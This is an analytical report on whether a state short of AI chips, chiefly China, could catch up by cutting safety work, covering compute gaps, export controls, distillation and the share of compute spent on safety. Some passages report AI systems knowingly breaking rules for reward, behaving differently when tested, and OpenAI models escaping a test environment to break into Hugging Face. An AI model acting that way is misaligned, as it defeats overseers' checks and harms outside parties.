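# Whether cutting safety work can speed up a state that lacks AI chips

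## The question and the argument in five premises

Developers of artificial intelligence train and run their most capable systems on very large numbers of specialised chips. American companies design the best of these chips, and since 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China, though it has loosened some restrictions along the way. China has strong AI laboratories but too few chips to supply them. A state in that position has to look for other ways to keep up, and one option is to cut safety work. Developers use chips, money and months of work to test their systems for dangerous behaviour and train them to behave well, and a government that wanted faster progress could let its developers stop. This report examines the claim that a state short of chips could catch up this way.

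Much of the writing on the subject is about the temptation to cut safety work. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction*, an essay from the months after OpenAI released GPT-4, warned that fear of losing a technological race could push companies and governments to cut corners. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, a leading American developer, adds that a neck-and-neck race would press companies in both countries to release models without prudent testing. But a state might be tempted by a cut that does it no good, and neither text examines what a state would gain from the cut.

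*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, comes closer, though it is about the leading state. It argues that safety rules would burden the United States far too little to matter compared with the difference in chips. If safety work is such a small burden for the leading state, the trailing state should gain little by dropping it. This inference from one state to the other could fail, because a state with few chips may divide them differently and may be short of other things too.

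### Terms

The *leader* is the state with the most capable AI systems, and the *laggard* is the state trying to catch up. Companies do most AI development in both the United States and China, so "the laggard drops safety work" means that its companies drop it, on the state's instruction or with its permission.

*Compute* is the computing capacity of AI chips, which developers use to train models, run experiments and serve users. The *compute gap*, R, is the leader's compute divided by the laggard's. The *lag* is the number of months since the leader reached the laggard's current capability. A large R can coexist with a short lag because the laggard also progresses through *diffusion*, which means using work that the leader has published or that the laggard has copied or imitated.

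*Safety work* covers evaluations for dangerous behaviour, alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers intend), containment and monitoring, and caution in release and use. The *safety tax*, which many writers call the alignment tax, is the extra money, compute and time a safer system takes compared with an equally capable one built without that work. The alignment researcher Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, splits it into performance taxes (the safer model does worse at some task), development taxes (researchers' time, compute, payments to human raters) and time-to-deployment taxes (the wait between a raw model and one fit for release). He also expresses the performance tax as the percentage of extra compute the aligned model needs when it runs to do the task as well as the unaligned one.

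The tax can be negative. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, to raw models of similar size, which were hard to use because they had not been trained to be helpful. A laggard that skipped this kind of alignment training would save some compute but get a worse product.

### A shortage of steel

A *binding constraint* is the scarce input that sets the pace, so adding more of any other input helps little. If a washing machine factory cannot get enough steel, its presses stand idle for part of every day. Suppose the manager dismisses the quality inspectors and uses the money to hire press operators. Output stays the same because the factory already had enough operators for the steel it could get, and faulty machines now ship along with the good ones.

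Dismissing the inspectors could help the factory in two ways, each with a counterpart in AI. If the inspectors cut up some finished machines to check the welds, dismissing them saves steel, but only as much as went into those samples. That steel corresponds to the compute that safety work uses. If finished machines had to wait for an inspector, the next delivery goes out sooner, but the factory makes no more machines a month than before. A developer that skips a long test before release is in much the same position, provided it would have kept building its next model during the test.

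The manager could also spend the saved wages on steel, if anyone would sell it. Export controls limit what Chinese developers can buy, but the think tank Brookings also lists limited capital among the reasons that they, and startups in particular, are short of compute. A startup short of capital might still be able to buy some chips with the money it saves on safety staff.

### What there is to cut

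"Dropping safety" could mean several different decisions. The first is to stop running evaluations, which test, for instance, whether a model can break into critical infrastructure or help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it deceives the people who run it. A developer needs specialists to design these tests, compute to run them, and time before release to act on the results. The Astral Codex Ten essay reports that, according to people who work at AI laboratories, most of the burden is complexity, personnel and delay. A laggard that stopped evaluating would therefore save mainly staff and time, along with some compute.

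Alignment work uses more of the scarce input, chips. Experiments on how to make a model behave well run on the same chips as experiments on how to make it stronger, so cutting alignment work frees compute for *capability research* (training stronger models and finding better methods) more directly than any other safety cut. It also frees researchers, but if a laboratory has too few chips, a researcher who moves to capability research has to wait for them. Some alignment work also has to stay for the model to be usable at all, as InstructGPT showed.

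Caution in deployment mostly takes calendar time, though monitoring a model in use also takes compute. A cautious developer releases a model to a few users before releasing it to everyone, keeps people in charge of consequential decisions, and sometimes holds a model back. A lagging state that gave all this up would have its systems at work sooner and in more places, but the systems would be no more capable. It could still gain ground on its rival this way. The Astral Codex Ten essay describes a Chinese strategy of accepting somewhat weaker models and putting them quickly into factories, drones and weapons. Bold deployment can also improve capability in one way, because developers use their own models to help build the next ones.

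### The sceptical argument

Someone who doubts that cutting safety would close the gap can set the case out as follows.

1. Compute mainly sets the laggard's pace.
2. Safety work takes a small part of the laggard's compute and time.
3. What a cut frees buys less than proportional progress.
4. The gap is much larger than that gain.
5. The added danger is not small.

Hence reckless development is a weak gamble: the laggard takes on a serious danger for a small gain in ground.

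Anthropic makes the bluntest case for the first premise. It argues that talent, data and better methods all matter, but that each "is irrelevant if the compute is insufficient", and that the search for better methods itself takes compute because researchers find them by running experiments. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter export controls, so it has an interest in this being true. The main complication comes from the same paper, which explains the closeness of Chinese models partly by smuggled chips and rented capacity in foreign data centres, both of which are still compute, and partly by *distillation*, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The pace of a laggard that relies on distillation depends on access to the leader's models as well as on chips. Distillation also takes some compute, as Anthropic notes, but the premise still needs the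 qualifier "mainly".

The second premise is about the *safety share*, the fraction of a developer's compute that goes to safety work, and about the equivalent fraction of its time. The laggard's share may differ from the leader's. Leike judged that most of the cost of aligning InstructGPT did not depend on the size of the model, and a fixed cost takes up a larger share of a smaller budget. But he adds that in practice bigger models justify bigger alignment teams, which would raise the leader's share. The laggard's share could also be lower because it does little safety work to begin with, in which case it would have little to cut.

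The third premise is based on diminishing returns. A developer runs its most promising experiments first, so freed compute goes to the next best ones. Some of the saving may also be lost if the developer has to repair faults after release that a test would have caught.

In the fourth premise, the sceptic compares the gain with the gap. Both must be measured in the same units, so freed compute is compared with R, or saved months with the lag. Whether the premise holds depends on circumstances, because a small gain could decide a close race. The Astral Codex Ten essay concedes that many small costs, added together, might tip such a race.

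The fifth premise, unlike the other four, concerns the harm the gamble could do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the worst case, in which a system much more intelligent than people pursues goals that nobody meant to give it and people can no longer stop it. The paper cites evidence that existing systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and that the most advanced ones can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently then. Skipping tests and alignment work makes such faults harder to find and fix. A defender of the gamble can reply that the laggard's systems are by definition behind the leader's, so the leader will have met many of the same dangers earlier, though the laggard would not automatically get the leader's safeguards. A defender can also reply that a disaster would fall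 partly on other countries, so a selfish government may count only the harm to its own.

If safety work took a larger share than the sceptic supposes, the fourth premise could still hold, provided the gap were large enough. The argument would be weakened more if the first premise were false. If staff or calendar time held the laggard back, a cut that freed very little compute could speed it up a lot, and comparing the freed compute with R would not show this effect.

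### The opposing argument

The argument on the other side begins with a trade-off. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) describes actors dividing their resources between performance, which raises their chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster. Rendall and colleagues warn of the consequence for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They write that developing it without regard for safety is "faster and easier", and that those prepared to throw safety aside may get to superintelligence first.

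In this argument, whoever is behind gains most by dropping safety work. A leader that drops its precautions risks the lead it already has. The laggard has no lead to lose, and if it believes that the first state to build very advanced AI will dominate the others, it sees little value in coming second. A month saved is then worth more to the laggard than to the leader. A shortage of chips may strengthen the incentive, because each chip used for safety tests is a bigger loss to a developer that has few. The advantage can be small at first, because a developer that gains a little on its rival with every generation of models will eventually catch up, and sooner if its models speed up its own research.

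The argument's weak point is the size of the speed gain. Rendall and colleagues support their claim by citing one unpublished paper from 2022, and they write about developers in general, not specifically those who lack chips. *To regulate or not* (2019) and similar formal race models assume that unsafe developers move faster, so they don't help establish the gain. The argument also requires that the leader not cut safety work in response. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how, when one company cuts its safety testing and the rest follow, all of them end up with less safety than they wanted and in much the same relative positions.

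A sceptic can accept that skipping safety work makes a developer somewhat faster. The disagreement is about how much faster, and whether the cut frees any resource that the lagging state is short of.

A small gain might be enough for a government that expects to lose. Political scientists use the term *gambling for resurrection* for taking a risk with poor odds because one expects to lose otherwise. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) analyses the problem formally for heads of state who intervene abroad and know more than their voters do. Prorok (2013) describes the same logic in civil wars, where leaders whose own side blames them for the war prolong a losing fight, hoping to turn the tide and escape punishment. Such a leader will fall anyway if the war ends badly, so he has little to lose from further defeats, and a stroke of luck could save him.

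Officials in a state that is losing ground in AI could reason the same way. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a serious risk of losing control over AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival. Even if all five premises are true, a government that reasons this way might still take that risk.

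## What a chip shortage limits, and how far behind it leaves China

The sceptical argument assumes that compute is the main limit on how fast the lagging state advances. If that is true of China, a lack of chips should have delayed some of its developers' models or kept them small, and losing more chips should slow the developers further. News reports from late 2026 describe delays of this kind. They also describe a shortage of answers from American models to train on, which began to affect Chinese developers at about the same time.

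### What developers use compute for

A language model acquires its basic capabilities in the first stage of training, called *pretraining*, by learning to predict very large amounts of text. Pretraining is one long run on many chips at once. A developer with half as many chips must run them for twice as long, train a smaller model, or use less text. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, uses three months as an example of a training run's length and points out that better-equipped rivals get further ahead during that time.

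Developers then refine the model for particular tasks, increasingly by *reinforcement learning*. They set the model a goal, such as solving a hard maths problem, let it make many attempts, and strengthen whatever led to success. Every attempt uses compute, so a developer with few chips can run fewer attempts on fewer problems. American firms now use more than half their compute for this and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Distillation lets a developer skip some of this work, because a stronger model's answers already show skills that the leader developed by trial and error.

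Developers also run experiments to choose their methods. Epoch AI finds that AI laboratories use most of their compute for experiments rather than final training runs. (This share can overlap with the one for reinforcement learning, which some experiments test.) A method that helps a small model may not help a large one, so researchers have to try promising ideas at considerable scale. With fewer chips, they try fewer ideas and take longer to find the good ones.

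Finally, developers use the same chips to run models for users. A developer that runs short has to turn customers away, answer them slowly, or take chips from research. It may also have to limit how long a model works on each question, which makes the model less capable in practice.

American companies cannot get enough chips either, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). So compute limits the leading country too, though it has much more compute than China.

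China's shortage of chips is worse than any shortage of researchers. According to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and publishes on AI risk, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and more of them now stay there. A Shanghai investor quoted by Hindustan Times worries that engineers will change jobs or leave the country if they have no chips to work with. Money is a tighter limit than the supply of researchers. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

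### The compute gap

Many published ratios compare only the compute that each country adds or manufactures in a year. These are usually larger than R, the gap in total compute, and are a better guide to how R will change than to its current value.

80,000 Hours puts total US AI computing power in late 2026 at roughly 16 times China's. Chip counts allow a rough check on that ratio. Analysts count chips of all kinds in equivalents of the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up China's legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and capacity rented abroad, and arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A second ChinaTalk article estimates how much compute China's AI workloads need and reaches nearly the same number, though its author says this method involves more guesswork.

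The figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling, imply that at the end of 2025 China had about 2 million H100-equivalents, not counting capacity rented abroad, and the world had about 22 million. All other countries together therefore had about ten times as much as China, so the United States alone had less than that. R has probably risen since, because the United States added far more in 2026 than China did. Still, 16 is a rough figure and may be high.

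*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tight export controls, projected that without exports or smuggling, the United States would obtain 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. The range is wide because Nvidia's Blackwell chips can calculate with shorter, less precise numbers than older or Chinese chips can, and the American advantage depends on how much American developers use this ability. The report projected that unlimited sales of the H200, the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation, would cut the ratio to between 1.2 and 6.7.

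That second projection has not come true, although American policy moved towards it. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the H200 and began to review applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Beijing then told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying the chips, to protect China's own chip industry. Hindustan Times reports that many of the chips are said to be in storage in Hong Kong.

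China's factories could not fill the gap. In testimony in June 2026, David Feith cited Institute for Progress estimates that American production in 2026 would equal 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, at least 43 times Huawei's, which would equal between 62,000 and 160,000. The Council on Foreign Relations report *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes generous assumptions about Huawei's output and still projects that it will fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei relies on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which export controls keep from buying the most advanced machines. High-speed memory is also scarce. The Chinese maker CXMT has started producing an older type, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

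China has far more compute than these production figures suggest because it gets so much from abroad. The Institute for Progress attributes nearly a quarter of China's supply to remote access and another fifth to smuggling, Hindustan Times reports. The rest, a little over half, is chips that Chinese companies imported legally or bought from domestic makers. Epoch AI's estimate for smuggling is higher, about a third, partly because it leaves rented capacity out of the total. That estimate is also very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI worked from indictments and black-market reporting and had to guess how much smuggling goes undetected.

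By either estimate, China gets a large part of its compute through arrangements that the United States is trying to end.

### The lag in months

Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The lag is the time between an American model first reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. American companies developed every model that led the index in that period.

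Estimates for late 2026 are close to this average. 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives six to seven. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI comparison of Z.ai's GLM 5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which also found a lag of six or seven months. The article adds that the lag could grow to nine months. Researchers cited by Hindustan Times in October gave a shorter estimate of three to six months.

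The estimated lag depends on how it is measured. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and most of which are Chinese, have trailed closed models by an average of four months or eight index points since January 2026. But Epoch AI also reports that the leading score rises by about 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points would take nearly seven months. The two estimates can differ because the leading score jumps with each big release.

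Comparisons of scores at a single date are even harder to interpret. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported Stanford's finding that the two countries' best models were 2.7 per cent apart. In November, Tom's Hardware found that the leading American model scored 65 points and the leading Chinese one 47 on another index, run by the firm Artificial Analysis. Converting either gap into months requires knowing how fast scores on that index have been rising.

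All these measures probably understate China's lag a little. Epoch AI warns that a distilled model may do better on particular tests than in general use. Public scores also leave out any stronger models that American developers have finished but not released. The best available estimate of the lag is six to seven months for models the public can use, and the real gap may be somewhat larger.

### The rule on overseas data centres

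Earlier controls covered the sale of chips but let Chinese companies rent the same chips in other countries. They rented heavily, especially in Malaysia and Singapore. According to 80,000 Hours, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model there on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

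The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted this in an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China more computing power than roughly 750 H100s provide. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer cannot stay below the limit by spreading its work across them.

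The rule also covers middlemen who train models for Chinese companies, as the law firm Katten explains in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, the regulator presumes the supplier knew of a forbidden use. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company.

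Providers that were already renting out more than the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). That period ends on 17 February 2027, and the bureau will decide the requests one by one. How much compute China loses will depend on those decisions and on enforcement. Moonshot, a Beijing developer, is already trying to rent more compute in Europe, and a consultant quoted by Hindustan Times expects middlemen to try Japan or Kazakhstan.

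### Delays and their reported causes

The most detailed account of the effects is *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times that relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One source blamed this partly on American safeguards against distillation. The company then hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the new rule could delay that until 2027.

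Moonshot rents the compute it trains on and prefers foreign providers. It has released a major model every six months, in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, because capacity in China could not make up the difference. It has also reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. If so, Moonshot could pay for the chips, which suggests that money was not what held it back.

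Larger companies such as Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are believed to have big stockpiles of Nvidia chips to draw on, although Tencent's president told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come later, Hindustan Times reports. Companies that build applications on existing models have hardly been affected by the rule, the founder of one such firm told AFP in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

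Blocking distillation and limiting compute slow development at different stages. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Voice of America that measures against distillation are felt sooner because they affect the refinement of existing models between big releases. Limits on rented compute do more harm to the pretraining of new flagship models.

The measures against distillation seem to be working for now. Anthropic says they have cut the amount of data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, though it does not claim that this will last. According to one of Reuters' sources, Moonshot has turned to distilling models from Google and Meta. Moonshot has denied that distillation accounts for the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the architecture.

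None of these reports names safety testing or alignment work as a cause of delay, though the reporters were writing about export controls and may have missed a smaller cause. But Z.ai had not finished training GLM-5.5 when Reuters described the delay, so final safety tests were not yet holding it up. Dropping those tests would not have brought the November release back on schedule.

The Moonshot forecast is the most direct evidence for the premise because it links a loss of compute to slower progress at a single company. However, it is a forecast relayed by an anonymous source, and it concerns a complete cut-off that may not happen. The Z.ai case is weaker evidence because part of that delay came from losing access to American models.

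The shortage could ease as domestic chips improve. The bank UBS estimates that Chinese makers could supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025. But a larger domestic share won't necessarily mean more compute if foreign chips disappear from the market and domestic ones are weak. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs about 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with at least 35 quadrillion for Nvidia's newest chip. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese hardware was catching up on several measures but still faced major bottlenecks. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

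### Doing much with few chips

The obvious objection is that skill may be able to replace chips, in which case compute would not determine how fast AI advances. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones and said it had spent $6 million on training. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, took about a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's o1, though it calls its own figure for o1 speculative. A shortage can push developers to use compute more efficiently. DeepSeek invented methods that other companies now use, and Z.ai claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), match models three or four times its size.

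The price of a training run understates the compute needed to develop a model, because it leaves out the earlier experiments, which use most of the compute. Epoch AI finds that Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. R1 also came out after o1 had shown that training a model to reason step by step would work. Several other developers trained such models within months, some with much less compute than OpenAI.

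A second reply is that efficiency narrows a gap only if it helps the laggard more than the leader. DeepSeek publishes its methods, and American companies read them. If both sides become twice as efficient, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold. Some methods help the larger developer more because they save more compute at greater scale. The leader can also pay more for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living.

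Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a newer case. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests for which Moonshot published results, and beat the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose those tests, but independent rankings also placed K3 third in the world. K3 is a weak example of doing without chips, because it has 2.8 trillion parameters and Moonshot rents its training compute, looking abroad for it first.

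Distillation helps the laggard more than the leader, who has no stronger model to learn from. In one study, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after training on 800,000 examples from the company's best model. Gains across many subjects are harder to measure. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but not enough to make up for a tenfold gap. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes about half of the distance between Chinese and American models. 80,000 Hours compares this effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

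Chinese developers get other help from the United States. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer list espionage and purchased training material alongside smuggled chips and distillation. ByteDance's founder has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he told staff that copying could keep closing the gap but would hardly let them pull ahead.

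The premise therefore holds for China, with qualifications. Compute limits most of what Chinese developers do, and efficient use has stretched their supply but is no substitute for more of it. Access to American models also matters a great deal. It remains puzzling that China is only six or seven months behind with perhaps a sixteenth of the leader's compute. Distillation explains only part of this. Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours estimate that the lag would be about 13 months on compute alone, and ChinaTalk puts it at 13 to 14 months if China could not follow closely behind American developers. Even that would be a short lag given the difference in compute.

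## What safety work costs in compute, money and performance

China's developers are short of chips, so how much they could gain by cutting safety work depends first on how many chips it uses. There is little public evidence on this, mainly partial figures that two American companies released in 2026, rough estimates, and research on whether safety training makes models worse. The figures are percentages of different things, such as all research compute, the work that a monitoring system covers, or the price of a training run, so they can't be compared without conversion.

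### Extra compute for the same answer

Leike's performance tax is the easiest of his three taxes to express in compute. If alignment training leaves a model slightly worse at mathematics, the developer can often recover the lost accuracy by letting the model try each problem more than once and keeping the best attempt. A model that always needs two attempts to do as well as before uses twice the compute, which Leike calls a 100 per cent tax.

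Leike's second example contains a slip. The model needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, and he multiplies four by 10 per cent to get a tax of 40 per cent. His first example counted only the extra attempt, and only three of the four attempts here are extra, so by the same rule the tax is 30 per cent. For every 100 tasks, the model makes 130 attempts, one each for 90 tasks and four each for the other ten.

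A developer that removes such a tax saves a smaller share of its compute than the percentage suggests, because the percentage is measured against the compute needed without the tax. Removing a 100 per cent tax frees half of the compute that runs the model, and removing a 30 per cent tax frees 23 per cent (30 parts in 130).

OpenAI has published a real figure for monitoring, which takes extra compute when a model runs but does not change the model itself. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then introduced closer monitoring of its riskiest work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the new system adds about 20 per cent to the compute used for the work it covers. By the same conversion,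 switching it off would free about a sixth (20/120) of the total compute used for that work.

How much compute a company would free by switching off the monitoring system depends on how much of its work the system covers. If it covered half, the company would free about 9 per cent of its compute. By November OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). However, the 20 per cent figure was for the riskiest work, and lighter monitoring may be enough elsewhere.

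### What alignment training does to performance

The first version of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored lower on some standard question-answering and translation tests after alignment training. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original pretraining text into the alignment training.

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) summarises later research. Lin and colleagues (2024) measured how performance on ordinary tasks changed as models became better aligned, and found that averaging the parameters of different versions of a model gave the best compromise between performance and alignment. Mou and colleagues (2025) found a small but measurable loss of performance with a method that adjusts a model through a small number of parameters. Huang and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning suffered more than other abilities. Hu and colleagues (2025) found that calibration, which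 is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, worsened.

The finding on reasoning matters most for a state that is behind in AI, because Chinese developers compete with models trained to reason step by step. It gives those developers some motive to do less safety training. But the size of the loss depends on the training method, and a developer that wants its reasoning scores back can switch to a method that lowers them less, at little cost and without giving up alignment.

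Alignment training can also make a model more useful, as it did with InstructGPT, and Leike notes that scores on several standard tests sometimes rose after it. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, the essayist Rohit Krishnan argues more broadly that much safety work is ordinary engineering that any company must do to sell a product. Users want a model that does what they ask, doesn't invent facts and doesn't flatter them.

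Krishnan also thinks the products of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi are further behind Western ones than their underlying models are, because Western companies put more effort into this kind of refinement. This is his impression, and he gives no measurements. If he is right, some Chinese developers would gain more by adding such work than by cutting it.

### A mathematical definition

Young also proposes what appears to be the first mathematical definition of the performance tax. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that a model's traits correspond to directions in this space, so that shifting the points one way makes the model safer, for instance by making it refuse dangerous requests, and shifting them another way makes it better at mathematics. Alignment training can shift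 the points only a limited distance, B, because developers penalise large changes to the model.

For a single capability, Young defines the tax rate τ as cos² α, where α is the angle between the safety direction and the capability direction. When the two directions are at right angles, τ is zero, and training can make the model safer without affecting its mathematical ability. For several capabilities, τ is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the space that the capability directions span.

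If the angle is 120 degrees, the two directions partly oppose each other, the cosine is −0.5 and τ is 0.25. Training that moves the points the full distance straight towards safety raises safety by B and lowers mathematical ability by half of B. Training can instead take a slightly different direction that leaves mathematical ability unchanged. Safety then rises by B√(1 − τ), or about 0.87B, which is 13 per cent less. According to Young, some recent training methods do roughly this by removing the part of each safety adjustment that would disturb other abilities.

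Squaring the cosine removes its sign, so angles of 60 and 120 degrees both give a rate of 0.25, although at 60 degrees moving towards safety improves the model's mathematics. Young describes a rate of 1 as meaning that any gain in safety reduces capability. By the paper's own formulas, this is true only when the two directions are exactly opposite. The rate is also 1 when they coincide, and then safety and capability rise together. A high τ therefore shows that safety and capability are closely linked, but the sign of the cosine is needed to tell whether improving safety raises or lowers capability.

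Young then asks how the tax changes with model size. Part of τ is permanent because some abilities are inherently related to safety. The rest is accidental and arises because a model packs many traits into a limited number of dimensions, so unrelated traits overlap a little. If the packing is random, the accidental part averages the number of unrelated capabilities divided by the number of dimensions. With 100 such capabilities, it is 0.01 in a model with 10,000 dimensions and 0.02 in one with 5,000. A laggard with smaller models would therefore face a higher tax, though the difference is tiny in this example. If the number of capabilities grows as fast as the number of dimensions, larger models have no advantage.

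This is only theory, and Young points out that the earlier experiments fit the definition but don't confirm it, because other explanations would fit them equally well. The theory also treats safety as a single direction, based on evidence about how AI models refuse requests, which is only a small part of safety. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that safety and capability must trade off one for one.

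### The share of compute that goes to safety

Leike roughly estimated InstructGPT's development tax at 5 to 20 per cent of the cost of developing GPT-3, the raw model it was built on. The estimate is dated, since both models are several generations old. The software, raters and researchers cost about the same whatever the model's size, so if OpenAI had used the same procedure on a model that cost ten times as much, the share would have been roughly 0.5 to 2 per cent.

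The best recent figure comes from Anthropic, which used about 6 per cent of its AI research compute for safety work in a sample week in July 2026, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. The share was 12 per cent for research carried out by AI itself. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because any compute that advanced safety and capability equally was counted as capability work.

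That way of counting suits the question of what a lagging state could cut. A government that wanted only speed would keep any safety research that made models equally more capable, so it could free only the compute used for the rest. But the figures rely on best-effort labels for a single week, as Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. The safety share would be low in a week when Anthropic ran a large training job. The share also depends on policy. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers agreed to slow down together.

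The 6 per cent is a share of research compute only. Gan cites an estimate that research and development took about 60 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 imply that at least 73 per cent went to uses other than serving paying customers, including free users and internal use. If research takes between 60 and 73 per cent of the total, safety research takes around 4 per cent of all Anthropic's compute. Monitoring and filtering the models that serve customers would add to that.

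Measuring safety work by compute also leaves out much of the effort. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the working weeks its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, partly through new hires and partly because existing researchers changed fields.

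Published accounts of spending don't list safety separately either. Epoch AI divides spending at Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai into research compute, other compute, staff and other costs.

The larger figures in the debate are promises or demands. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. The pledge doesn't show how much compute the researchers received, and it covered a fixed amount. If OpenAI's total compute later grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be 2 per cent of the new total. Gan also cites Bengio and colleagues (2024), who want developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

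Gan models an advanced AI developer and assumes that it gives 50 per cent of its compute to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. The 5 per cent is close to what Anthropic reported, but it should not count as a second measurement because it is assumed. Gan also assumes that half of what the developer learns about safety comes from models already in use and so needs no dedicated compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) uses an illustrative example in which capability research takes 66 per cent.

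Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job their chips run and publish the totals. They think thorough auditing could limit the error in those totals to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, the error would be larger than the entire share of compute Anthropic uses for safety, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a state had stopped its safety work.

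If safety work uses a share s of a pool of compute, stopping it increases the compute for the other work in that pool by a fraction s/(1 − s). The table converts the main figures this way.

| Source of the figure | Safety share | Kind of figure | Extra compute for other work if safety work stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soni: Anthropic's research, one week | 6% | Company estimate | 6.4% |
| Soni: research done by AI at Anthropic | 12% | Company estimate | 13.6% |
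| Constantin: OpenAI's monitored work | 17% | Company figure, converted | 20% |
| Gan: scenario for a whole developer | 5% | Assumption | 5.3% |
| Gan: OpenAI's pledge, if applied to all compute | 20% | Promise | 25% |

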